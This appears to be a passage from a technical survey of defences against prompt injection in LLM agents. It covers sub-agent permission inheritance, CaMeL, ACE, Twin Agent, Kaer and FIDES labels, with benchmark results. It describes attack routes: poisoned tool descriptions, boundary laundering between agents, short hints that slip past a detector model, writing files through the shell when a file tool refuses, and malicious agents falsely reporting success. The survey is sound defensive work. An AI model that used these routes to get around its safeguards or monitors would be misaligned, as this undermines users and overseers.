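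Users can give permission once, for a session or permanently. The longer options reduce the number of dialogs, but they also weaken the boundary. Permanent permission does not apply to irreversible actions such as sending an email or buying something. If a user lets the mail plugin use the drive for a whole session, a malicious email that arrives an hour later can make the plugin use the drive too, and no dialog will appear until the plugin tries to send something.

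Li and colleagues criticise IsolateGPT for this reliance on users, which they expect to cause fatigue in tasks with many steps. The high approval rates in Claude Code and in Yan's experiment suggest they are right, and IsolateGPT's protection depends on users refusing harmful requests. Its warnings could help by drawing attention to unusual requests, but they depend on the planner's plan. An attacker who can change the plan through a plugin's description might also be able to remove the warning.

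Companies have started to use a second model to review an agent's actions before asking the user. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a mode in which Codex sends a planned action and some recent context to a reviewing sub-agent, which can approve low-risk actions without interrupting the user. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that Claude Code and Codex both combine fixed rules with a model reviewer. If Codex's reviewer times out or gives a malformed answer, the harness refuses the action.

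A model reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can be misled. Li, Huang and colleagues tested such a reviewer in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) and found that it received text controlled by the agent it was supposed to check. That text may have come from a malicious plugin, so the plugin can influence the reviewer's context too.

### Sub-agents in coding tools

A *sub-agent* is a model instance with its own context that an agent starts for part of a task. For example, a coding agent can have a sub-agent run a long series of tests and report only the ones that failed. Sub-agents are the most common form of separate context in current products.

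According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent in Claude Code starts without the parent's conversation or the files the parent has read. The parent's model writes it a message describing the task. The harness adds the sub-agent's own system prompt, the project's instruction files and memory, a summary of the project's version-control status, and the full text of any skills the developer has chosen to preload. Two built-in sub-agents, for research and planning, do not receive the instruction files or the version-control summary. A *fork* is a sub-agent that inherits the parent's whole conversation, so its input is no longer isolated, as Anthropic acknowledges.

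*When Child Inherits* (2026) describes such differences formally. Let *m*(*a*) be the memory or context that a parent *a* can access, and let *b* be its sub-agent. Then *m*(*b*) must satisfy one of three limits:

- full inheritance: *m*(*b*) ⊆ *m*(*a*)
- partial inheritance: *m*(*b*) ⊆ σ(*a*, *b*), where σ(*a*, *b*) is the part of *m*(*a*) that the parent selects
- no inheritance: *m*(*b*) = ∅

A fork has full inheritance, and an ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code comes close to partial inheritance. The weakness is in the selection, σ. In Claude Code, the parent's model does much of the selecting when it writes the task message, and that model may already have read untrusted text. If the assistant gets Larkcab's quote and then starts a sub-agent for Hexride, the quote stays out of the new context only if the parent's model omits it.

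### Inherited permissions

The same model requires that a sub-agent have access only to the resources its role needs. Current products allow broader access by default. A Claude Code sub-agent inherits the parent's permissions and its tools, including those from MCP servers, except for a few tools that depend on the main conversation. A developer can remove tools or choose stricter settings, but if the parent runs without permission prompts or accepts file edits automatically, the sub-agent does too, regardless of its own settings.

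Codex sub-agents similarly inherit the sandbox policy, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. Codex also applies the user's approval choices from the session to a sub-agent, even if the sub-agent's configuration file has different defaults. Developers can mark individual sub-agents as read-only.

The *Ring-0 by Default* experiments, on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, confirmed that sub-agents inherit their parents' permissions. They also showed why removing a tool may not remove the agent's ability to do what the tool did. Access checks were in individual tools, so when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the shell. One of Anthropic's example sub-agents, "no-writes", lacks the two file-editing tools but keeps the shell. To prevent writing, a developer would also have to restrict the shell, preferably with the operating system's sandbox.

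Few developers seem to change the defaults. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) cites a study of 2,926 code repositories in which sub-agent configurations were rare. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each delegation pass on fewer permissions, limited to the task, instead of letting the sub-agent inherit its parent's, and that every privileged action need its own check. A message from the parent would then not count as proof that the user had authorised an action. Claude Code already follows part of this advice, because no message from another agent can approve a pending permission request.

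### Saving context or enforcing security

Anthropic and OpenAI both present sub-agents mainly as a way to manage context. Anthropic recommends one when a side task would fill the main conversation with logs or search results that nobody will need again. OpenAI recommends them to avoid "context pollution", where useful information gets buried, and "context rot", where the model becomes less reliable as the conversation fills up. Anthropic also lists enforcing constraints as a benefit, by which it means limiting the tools a sub-agent can use.

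Separating contexts can limit an attack even when a developer does it only for convenience. If a sub-agent reads a malicious web page, the page's text stays in the sub-agent's context and only the final report reaches the parent. But the report is free text written by a model that has read the page, so it can still carry the attack. Claude Code now scans the report before the parent's model reads it. If part of the report imitates the harness's messages, the scan inserts a backslash so that it looks like ordinary text. The scan also adds a warning line if the report imitates certain system tags or mentions settings that switch off permission checks. It never removes anything or judges whether the report is malicious. Anthropic says that scanning does not replace restricting what a sub-agent can reach.

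A developer could use these features to build something close to IsolateGPT. Claude Code lets a sub-agent connect to an MCP server that the main conversation does not have, so the server's tool descriptions never enter the main context. The assistant could have one sub-agent with only Larkcab's server and another with only Hexride's, neither with a shell or file access. That would stop either company's tool description from shadowing the mail tool.

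Both reports would still return to the parent, which has the drive and the mail tool and usually the broadest permissions of any part of the agent. An instruction that survives in Hexride's report therefore reaches the place where it can do the most harm. In this respect the design is worse than IsolateGPT's, which compares the fares in a spoke with no plugin. The developer could add a third sub-agent without tools to compare the fares, but its report would also go to the parent.

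Separate contexts can also make it harder for a model to recognise and refuse a harmful task. In the experiments of *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), a coordinating model gave work to specialists that received only their own instructions. When the overall task was harmful, the coordinator tended to split it into narrow steps without passing on the task's purpose. Each specialist then has less information for recognising the harm. The same would apply to a sub-agent that receives one innocent-looking step of an injected plan.

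*AgentSys* (2026) describes a system designed from the start to use a separate context as a security boundary. For each tool result, a short-lived worker model extracts the information that the main agent needs. The worker does not receive the conversation, the agent's long-term memory or even the user's request, so it has little private data to leak if the result contains an injected instruction. The worker must answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and the main agent rejects anything that does not parse as a JSON object. This keeps the raw result out of the main context. However, a text field in a valid JSON object can still contain an instruction telling the main agent to add $10 to Larkcab's fare.

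## Gates between contexts: fixed plans, typed results and references

AgentSys still lets free text reach its main agent. Stricter gates limit what the planner receives from a *quarantined model*, which reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. Some gates pass the planner only simple values, and others pass only the names of stored results. In the strictest designs, the planner must finish the whole plan before any model reads untrusted text.

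### Typed results

A choice among *N* values carries at most log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the quarantined model has to pick one of eight values, its answer carries at most

log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

If it may write 200 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is

200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 200 × 16.6 ≈ 3,300 bits.

An attacker can write a detailed instruction in 3,300 bits, including an address to send data to, but with three bits can only select one of the outcomes the developer prepared for. That can still do harm, for example if one of the eight values means "pay the invoice".

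In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) allow four types across the gate: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list of strings that the developer has checked. FIDES, a label-based system, includes a similar idea. A reply can combine several such values, but Jacob and colleagues keep lists short because a long list of numbers could spell out text. By the same reasoning, a single number needs a limited range.

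They built three agents this way:

- *Shopping.* The quarantined model reads each product review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner receives only the median scores and the number of reviews, so one false review has little influence.
- *Scheduling.* The quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of one-hour time slots. It stores the description of the meeting separately, and the harness copies it into the calendar without showing it to the planner.
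- *Bug fixing.* A quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns a category, the expected size of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A second agent uses these to write three repair plans. A judge that has read the report returns only the number of the best plan, and a further agent carries it out.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed results | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, typed results |
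|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing because scores and time slots contain almost everything the planner needs. But much of a bug report's value is in the explanation, and the developers also had to experiment a lot before they found a suitable set of fields for it. Larkcab's and Hexride's quotes suit this kind of gate well because prices are numbers.

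### References

Sometimes the planner doesn't need to know what a result contains. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a design that gives the planner only a name for each result. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, uses a privileged model as the planner, a quarantined model, and a controller, which is ordinary software. To summarise the user's latest email, they work as follows:

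1. The planner asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The planner tells the controller to display `$VAR2` to the user.

An instruction in the email can spoil the summary, but it never enters the context of a model with tools. Willison allows one exception, for answers from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check these before passing them on. He calls his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also doesn't stop a summary from tricking the user into copying private data to an attacker's website.

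Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in the notes of their last meeting. The planner produces a correct plan to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But if an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model can return the attacker's address. The planner then sends the document to the attacker, although it never received the planted instruction.

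### ACE: a plan made without the plugins

The planner can still choose its next step after a tool has run if the system uses typed results or references, but not if it uses a fixed plan. ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) fixes the plan and also keeps the plugins' descriptions away from the planner. Li and colleagues designed it in response to weaknesses they had found in IsolateGPT, and presented it at NDSS in 2026. It handles a request in four steps.

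**Abstract plan.** A model receives the user's request and invents the tools it would need, called *abstract apps*. Each has a name, a description, and input and output types. For a request to summarise a file, these might be a document loader and a text summariser. The model then writes a program that uses them, in a restricted form of Python with typed variables, if-statements and simple loops. Its input doesn't list the user's installed plugins, although it can include a description of the agent's general abilities from a trusted source.

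To match an abstract app with a plugin, ACE first discards plugins whose descriptions have little in common with the app. For each remaining pair, a model decides whether the plugin can do the job and how to convert its inputs and outputs. It checks each pair separately, so one plugin's description can't make it reject another plugin.

**Static check.** The user's policy gives each plugin a clearance, such as "financial" or "personal". Before anything runs, ACE traces which sources contribute to each variable and rejects the plan if data would reach a plugin without the right clearance. For example, it rejects a plan that loads bank details and passes them to an email plugin cleared only for personal data. ACE also covers indirect leaks by treating anything assigned inside an if-statement as derived from the condition. If a program sets *b* to 0 or 1 depending on the first character of a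 secret, *b* reveals something about the secret without copying it.

**Isolated execution.** The program runs in a container that has no access to files and can't call plugins directly. The program sends each request to an orchestrator, which is ordinary software. The orchestrator runs the plugin in a separate container with only the permissions the plugin needs, and checks the type of the plugin's output.

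All three attacks that had worked on IsolateGPT failed against ACE. In the fare comparison, QuickRide again returned an instruction to report false prices. ACE gave the user MetroHail's correct fare and a type error in place of QuickRide's.

On the 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark, ACE never ran the attacker's chosen plugin. It ran the plugin the user's task required in 60.2% to 85.3% of cases, depending on the models. Most failures happened during matching with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and while the program ran with Qwen 2.5. InjecAgent's simulated plugins are too limited to show whether the final answer is correct. The LangChain benchmark, also used for IsolateGPT, checks answers. With GPT-4.1, ACE got 95% right with one tool, 80% with 26 tools, and 85.7% on questions about a database. The average query cost $0.01 with one tool and $0.27 with 26, mainly because a model must judge every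 pair during matching.

ACE can still run a malicious plugin if its description suits the task, as happened three times in 2,000 trials on another benchmark. Li and colleagues reasonably don't count these runs as prompt injections. But the plugin still receives whatever data the plan sends it, so the clearances still matter.

ACE has other limitations. Its developers can't prove that the static check catches every leak, because Python is too complex. ACE also treats each request separately and assigns exactly one plugin to each abstract app. In the fare test, the user named both companies. If the user asked only for "the cheapest ride", the planner would have no information about how many fare plugins were installed.

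### CaMeL: checks on each value

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduces CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which tackles the problem of Bob's address. As Willison explains, the planner turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python before any tool runs. An interpreter executes the program and stores the results as variables that the planner can't read. To extract a fact from untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model and specifies the answer's type.

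The interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags *capabilities*, but unlike the tokens that Hardy favoured, they don't authorise their holder to do anything. The interpreter uses them to apply *policies*, which are rules it checks before each tool call. For example, a policy might allow emails only to trusted recipients. Bob's address comes from the meeting notes, so if it isn't on the user's list of trusted addresses, CaMeL asks the user before it sends the document.

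CaMeL's checks are more precise than ACE's because they apply to the values in a particular run. But its planner reads the tools' descriptions, which CaMeL treats as trustworthy. Hexride's description could therefore still influence the plan unless someone checks it first.

Hiding results from the planner can also protect the user's privacy. The company that runs the planner never receives the contents of emails or files, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. When a plan requires more information about private files than the request contains, *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner an abstract graph of object types and relationships, without names or contents. Across 60 tasks, this disclosed no item marked as sensitive and reduced utility by less than 2.2%.

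AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. Two research groups compared CaMeL with an undefended agent on it:

| Source | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *DRIFT* (2025) | GPT-4o mini | 48.3% | 35.4% | 30.7% | 0% |
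| Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0% |

The second comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL, because the researchers gave its planner three attempts at a working program instead of the usual ten. They put the result with ten attempts at about 35%.

CaMeL also uses more tokens. In *DRIFT*'s test it used 6.09 million, about seven times the undefended agent's 0.82 million. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured a smaller increase with GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The two tests used different models, and a median is less sensitive than a total to a few tasks that need many attempts.

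CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 tasks in which a main agent delegates professional work to specialists. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to document the format of every tool's output, because a planner can't write code to process a result without knowing its format. They used no policies, so these figures don't include work lost to refusals or user approvals.

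### A plan for the ride request

In the style of CaMeL, a planner could turn the request for the cheaper ride into this program. It leaves out the pick-up point and the time:

```
booking = drive_search("hotel booking, next week")
hotel = quarantined_model("Find the hotel's address",
                          booking, type=Address)
fare_l = larkcab_fare(hotel)
fare_h = hexride_fare(hotel)
if fare_l <= fare_h:
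    text = f"Larkcab: {fare_l}"
else:
    text = f"Hexride: {fare_h}"
send_email(to="sam@example.com", body=text)
```

The interpreter would run it as follows:

| Call | Data it receives | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Search the drive | Words from the user's request | The drive tool may search but not write |
| Quarantined model | The booking document | The answer must be an address |
| Larkcab | The hotel's address | Fare plugins may receive this address, and the reply must be a number |
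| Hexride | The hotel's address | Fare plugins may receive this address, and the reply must be a number |
| Send the email | A company name and a price | The recipient must come from the user's request |

In the shared context, the model wrote Hexride's request after reading the booking and Larkcab's price. Here, the request contains only the hotel's address, which the quarantined model found before either company replied. Removing Larkcab's reply from the history would not change the request, so it passes the noninterference test. Larkcab could still prevent the call to Hexride if a badly formed reply stopped the whole program, so the program should record a missing price and continue.

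The two prices determine which branch of the if-statement runs, so untrusted data still influences what the program does. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*. An attacker can steer the program into a branch that the planner wrote, but can't add a new one.

### Wrong data in a permitted slot

None of these checks can verify Larkcab's price. Larkcab could quote $5 for a ride that will cost $30, and the assistant would recommend it. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that typed results have the same limitation, because an attacker can manipulate the quarantined model into returning misleading values of the right type.

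The hotel's address poses a greater risk because it is text. An instruction hidden in the booking could lead the quarantined model to return a different address or add private details from the document. If the type check accepts any string that looks roughly like an address, those details will go to both fare companies. A safer harness would look the address up on a map and send only its coordinates.

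Software gates have the same weakness, as the attack on OpenSSL's isolated keys shows. Agent developers can use some of the same remedies, such as rejecting prices outside a plausible range, comparing a value with an independent source, or asking the user before an irreversible action. CaMeL's policies help when the origin of a value matters, as with Bob's address, but a price that really comes from Larkcab can still be false.

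This objection limits what typed gates and fixed plans can guarantee, but they are still useful. In a shared context, Larkcab's reply could misstate the price and also redirect the email or request a private file. With the fixed plan, Larkcab can affect only the price and the choice that depends on it, so the developer has far fewer possible values to check.

CaMeL's developers also acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain the policies. Willison, who quotes them, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security rules.

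### Passing data to another agent

A fixed plan can lose its protection when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the main agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack, a messaging service. A database agent fetched the applications, one of which contained a malicious instruction. The main agent's planner never read that instruction, but its program inserted the summary into the instructions for a notification agent.

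The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its planner read the malicious instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction to the next. They prove that if agents can call one another as tools and at least one ordinary tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can ask for common combinations, such as calling one tool and passing its result to another.

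*Multi-CaMeL* splits each message that one agent sends another into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and variables, which the planner can refer to only by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps each variable's record of origin when the variable moves to the next agent.

The researchers tested five models on 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against undefended agents, 0.2% when every agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that beat the separate CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL reduced the success rate on ordinary professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The free-text task messages that coding agents write for their sub-agents have the same weakness.

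### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The ride request suits a fixed plan because its steps are predictable. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that many tasks are less predictable. If a web service has changed, for instance, an agent may have to read the new documentation, call a different address and process the reply differently. A plan can include branches for a few likely failures, but a developer can't list every error that might appear during debugging.

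Planning is also difficult when tools have unpredictable effects. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied fixed plans to small sets of well-defined tools. In a browser, the result of a click depends on the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Output rose about 35-fold, from 13,120 tokens to 456,105, while input rose by only about 64%. This was partly because the planner had to write long programs covering many possible situations.

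Software engineering is an extreme case. Hu and colleagues tested an agent that had to repair bugs without any information from the bug report. It fixed none, whereas the undefended agent fixed 61.2%.

### Short hints

Hu and colleagues designed *Twin Agent* to recover this lost ability by letting a little free text through. An Explore Agent reads the bug report and follows the work of a Safe Agent, which can run commands and edit files but can't read the report. At each step, the Explore Agent may send a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next. The hint needs to include only what the Safe Agent hasn't already found.

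A second model blocks hints that look like prompt injections, and the Safe Agent's instructions tell it to treat hints as background information. The design assumes an attacker will struggle to write an instruction that is short enough to fit in a hint, evades the second model and gets a strong model to follow it.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Twin Agent | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, Twin Agent |
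|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench (software repair) | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent (customer records and finance) | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

For AgentDojo, the researchers raised the limit to 200 characters. Success on the messaging tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a large drop that is not apparent from the overall result. On software repair, Twin Agent cost about twice as much as the undefended agent.

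The researchers also tested an attack designed specifically for Twin Agent, unlike the earlier ones. They used an automated search to find short, persuasive hints, then added text to the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy one. When they tested the Explore Agent separately, it copied the hint every time. In complete runs on 232 bugs, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 (4.7% of the 232). The researchers repeated those 11 runs five times each without another success, which suggests that the outcome depends on chance. An attacker who can keep submitting bug reports might therefore still succeed eventually.

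Twin Agent therefore offers no guarantee like CaMeL's. Its boundary still relies on a model to resist malicious instructions, which puts the model back in the trusted computing base. Developers can adjust the risk by changing the hint limit. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more successful.

*SecureClaw* (2026) makes a similar compromise. It lets the agent choose its next action after each result, as an ordinary agent does. On AgentDojo, it completed 59 of 97 tasks, and 4 of 629 attacks succeeded. An adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 tasks and stopped every attack. Willison considers even a 99% success rate at stopping attacks a "failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. By that standard, neither Twin Agent nor *SecureClaw* can replace a fixed plan where one is practical.

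### Repairing a plan without reading the reply

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), from the group that also developed ACE, lets the planner revise its plan but keeps it away from free text. The planner divides a task into steps for several agents, any of which may be malicious. If a step fails, the agent chooses the reason from a fixed list of options such as "endpoint access denied" and "input artifact absent". The planner never reads the agent's own explanation or its output.

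The planner can repair the unfinished part of the plan in seven ways: run a step again, rewrite its instructions, change its permissions, give it to another agent, add a step, remove one, or change which earlier results a step receives. Ordinary code then checks that the new plan respects the user's permissions and the rules about which agents may receive each result. If the planner wants a permission the user hasn't granted, the system has to ask the user.

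An agent can report any combination of 12 conditions, so a failure report has at most 2¹² = 4,096 forms, including the empty one. This puts Kaer's gate much closer to a typed result than to a hint:

| What the planner may receive | Upper limit |
|---|---:|
| One of eight values | 3 bits |
| Two review scores from 0 to 10 | 7 bits |
| A failure report in Kaer | 12 bits |
| A hint of 100 keyboard characters | about 660 bits |
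| 200 tokens of free text | about 3,300 bits |

An agent can send more by failing repeatedly, but Kaer limits the number of repairs in each task.

To test the design, Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks with obstacles that agents discover only as they work, such as a broken document reader or data in an unknown format. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attack attempts and completed 64.3% of tasks when no agent was malicious. ControlValve, an earlier defence that fixes in advance which agents may call which others, blocked 69.8% of attempts and completed 54.3% of tasks. Microsoft's Magentic-One, which has no such defence, blocked 35.0% of attempts.

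In most of the attacks that still worked against Kaer, the malicious agent reported success and returned a harmful or false result, which Kaer stored and passed to later steps without checking. In a separate measurement, the researchers added a model to check each result, and the share of blocked attacks rose from about 87% to 96.8%.

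## Labels on data that several tools share

Fixed plans and typed results keep tools apart by limiting what the planner can read. A harness can instead let tools share data and track where each item came from. It attaches a *label* to every item, labels anything the agent derives from it, and checks the labels before each action. Labels are the nearest equivalent of FlexOS's shared-data annotations, but they have to follow data through copies, summaries and translations, while an annotation stays with one variable in memory. CaMeL's capabilities are labels of this kind for the variables of a program. Other systems also label the conversation of an agent that decides its next step as it goes.

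### Two parts and a join

The *integrity* part of a label records whether someone untrusted could have influenced the item. The *confidentiality* part lists who may read it. Write a label as (*i*, R), where *i* is T (trusted) or U (untrusted) and R is the set of permitted readers. Anything made from two items gets the *join* of their labels:

(*i*₁, R₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, R₂) = (*i*, R₁ ∩ R₂), where *i* is U if either input is U, and T otherwise.

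The result is as untrusted as its least trusted input and as secret as its most secret one.

Suppose the assistant looks for the hotel booking in the user's mailbox, mistakenly opens an email from a stranger, and then finds the booking on the drive.

| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted | The user and the stranger |
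| The booking document | Trusted | The user |
| The context after all three | Untrusted | The user |

The model now asks to send a message to the user's colleague Sam. The harness has two rules: nothing untrusted may prompt a message, and every recipient must be a permitted reader of its contents. The request breaks both, so the harness refuses it. It would refuse a message to the stranger for the same reasons, even if the stranger's email had led the model to request it. But the user did want to write to Sam, and the harness can't determine that from the labels.

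### A labelled history

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that works this way. Its simplest version, the basic planner with taint tracking, is an ordinary agent loop with labels added:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far. It labels the model's answer with the join of the labels on all the messages and tool descriptions the model received.
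2. If the answer requests a tool call, the call and its arguments take that label.
3. The harness checks the call against the policy and refuses it if the check fails.
4. Otherwise it runs the tool. The result gets the join of the call's labels and those of any stored data the tool may have read.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and updates the conversation's label.

The last label can only get stricter. Once one untrusted result arrives, every later request is untrusted too.

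Costa and colleagues start from the same two rules, for consequential actions and for confidentiality, but combine them differently for each tool. Deleting a file or sending money requires a trusted call. An email may go out if all its recipients are permitted readers and it contains no untrusted link. An email that fails this test may still go out from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended the disclosure. This policy would have allowed the message to Sam if the assistant had never opened the stranger's email.

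### Hiding results and asking about them

The full version of FIDES is designed to keep the conversation trusted for longer. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Unlike Willison's design, which hides every result, FIDES hides only those that would change the conversation's label. It can do this field by field, so the planner might see an email's date but not its text.

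Each argument then keeps its own label. A trusted request to send a message can include an untrusted summary as its text, while the policy still requires a trusted recipient. In the ride request, the stranger's email would stay in a variable, so the context would remain trusted and the agent could send the message to Sam.

Planners can do a lot with data hidden from them. In one test, the user asked FIDES's simpler variable-passing planner to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner listed the channels, fetched each one's messages, counted them without seeing any text, and passed on the right channel's name as a variable. But anyone who can post to a channel can change its message count, so untrusted people still had some influence over which channel was chosen.

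As in CaMeL, the planner can ask a quarantined model about a hidden item and specify the answer's type. FIDES adds this type to the label. Types form an order by how much information they can carry:

true-or-false ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

For example, the planner can request a yes-or-no answer on whether any of three emails proposes a meeting. It reads the answer, then has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. A policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted text.

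### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. For a given sequence of tool calls, let *g* be its combined effect on stored data. If two stores *d*₁ and *d*₂ differ only in their secrets, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must contain the same public data. This means the calls themselves copy no secret into public data. The property doesn't cover what someone can learn from *which* calls the agent makes. If the assistant contacts Hexride only when the booking is for two people, Hexride learns how many are travelling.

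Full noninterference would roughly mean forbidding the agent from taking any publicly visible action after it has read anything secret. Like ACE, *SPA* (2026) tracks indirect flows in plans written before execution, so if a plan contacts Hexride only for bookings of two, that call is as secret as the booking.

Like CaMeL, FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so its labels would not stop the shadowing attack on Cursor. Its design allows a label on the tool list, but if the harness marked Hexride's description untrusted, even the model's first answer would be untrusted, and the assistant could do almost nothing for the user.

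### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The last four columns show the percentage of ordinary tasks each planner completed when there was no attack. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly or that the policy allows by design.

| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
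| Basic | No | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding results isn't enough, because without the checks the planner can still open a malicious variable and carry on. No attack succeeded with the checks in place, but the researchers had marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks uses. This result therefore shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but not how easily a developer could get them right.

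Averaged over the four areas, FIDES with checks completed 50% of tasks, against 42% for the basic planner with checks and 84% for the unprotected one. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES reached 61%. Newer models would probably do better still, but only up to a point, because over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to choose its actions after reading data, which is often untrusted. Some banking tasks, for instance, require it to follow the instructions in a file, which the policy is supposed to block. Constrained answers, which the researchers left out of this test, might let the agent complete some of these tasks.

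### Why labels spread

The problem starts in step 1 of the loop, where the model's answer takes on every label in its context. In an ordinary program, an analyst can often show that a result doesn't depend on some input. But attention mixes the whole context, so the only label certain to be right is the join of them all. After a few steps, nearly everything is labeled both untrusted and secret, which security researchers call *label creep*.

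Splitting the work among several agents slows label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls shared among five agents, with labels that were never lowered. They counted a call as affected if it introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some. With four sensitive calls per task, the share of affected calls was about 5 percentage points higher in a star-shaped system, where messages pass through a central agent, than in an ideal layout, where agents that need each other's results talk directly. Confining the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the share. The usual arrangement of a parent and its sub-agents resembles the star, so it is a poor design for limiting label creep. Even the ideal layout had some creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that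 a usable system must sometimes lower a label.

### Finer labels

A developer can slow the spread of labels without giving up the guarantee by labelling smaller units. FIDES labels single fields, while *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) labels a sub-agent's whole run. The sub-agent reads untrusted data under its own label, and the parent can't read the result without raising its own label. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent may still call tools if its label permits the call.

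Labels can also distinguish between sources. With only "trusted" and "untrusted", Larkcab's and Hexride's replies have the same integrity, so the labels cannot show that Larkcab has altered Hexride's price. Costa and colleagues mention a more detailed version in which the integrity part is the set of everyone who could have written the item, and the join is the union of the two sets. The harness could then require that the fare it reports as Hexride's have Hexride as its only possible writer. A fare output by a model that had read both replies to compare them would fail this check, as it should, because the model could have mixed them up.

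Someone still has to supply the first labels, and many tools come with none. *APPA* (2026) handles this by giving data a partial label, made up of the known label information and a list of the unlabelled sources. Any check that passes with the partial label would also have passed if the developer had labelled those sources.

### Dropping the labels of inputs that didn't matter

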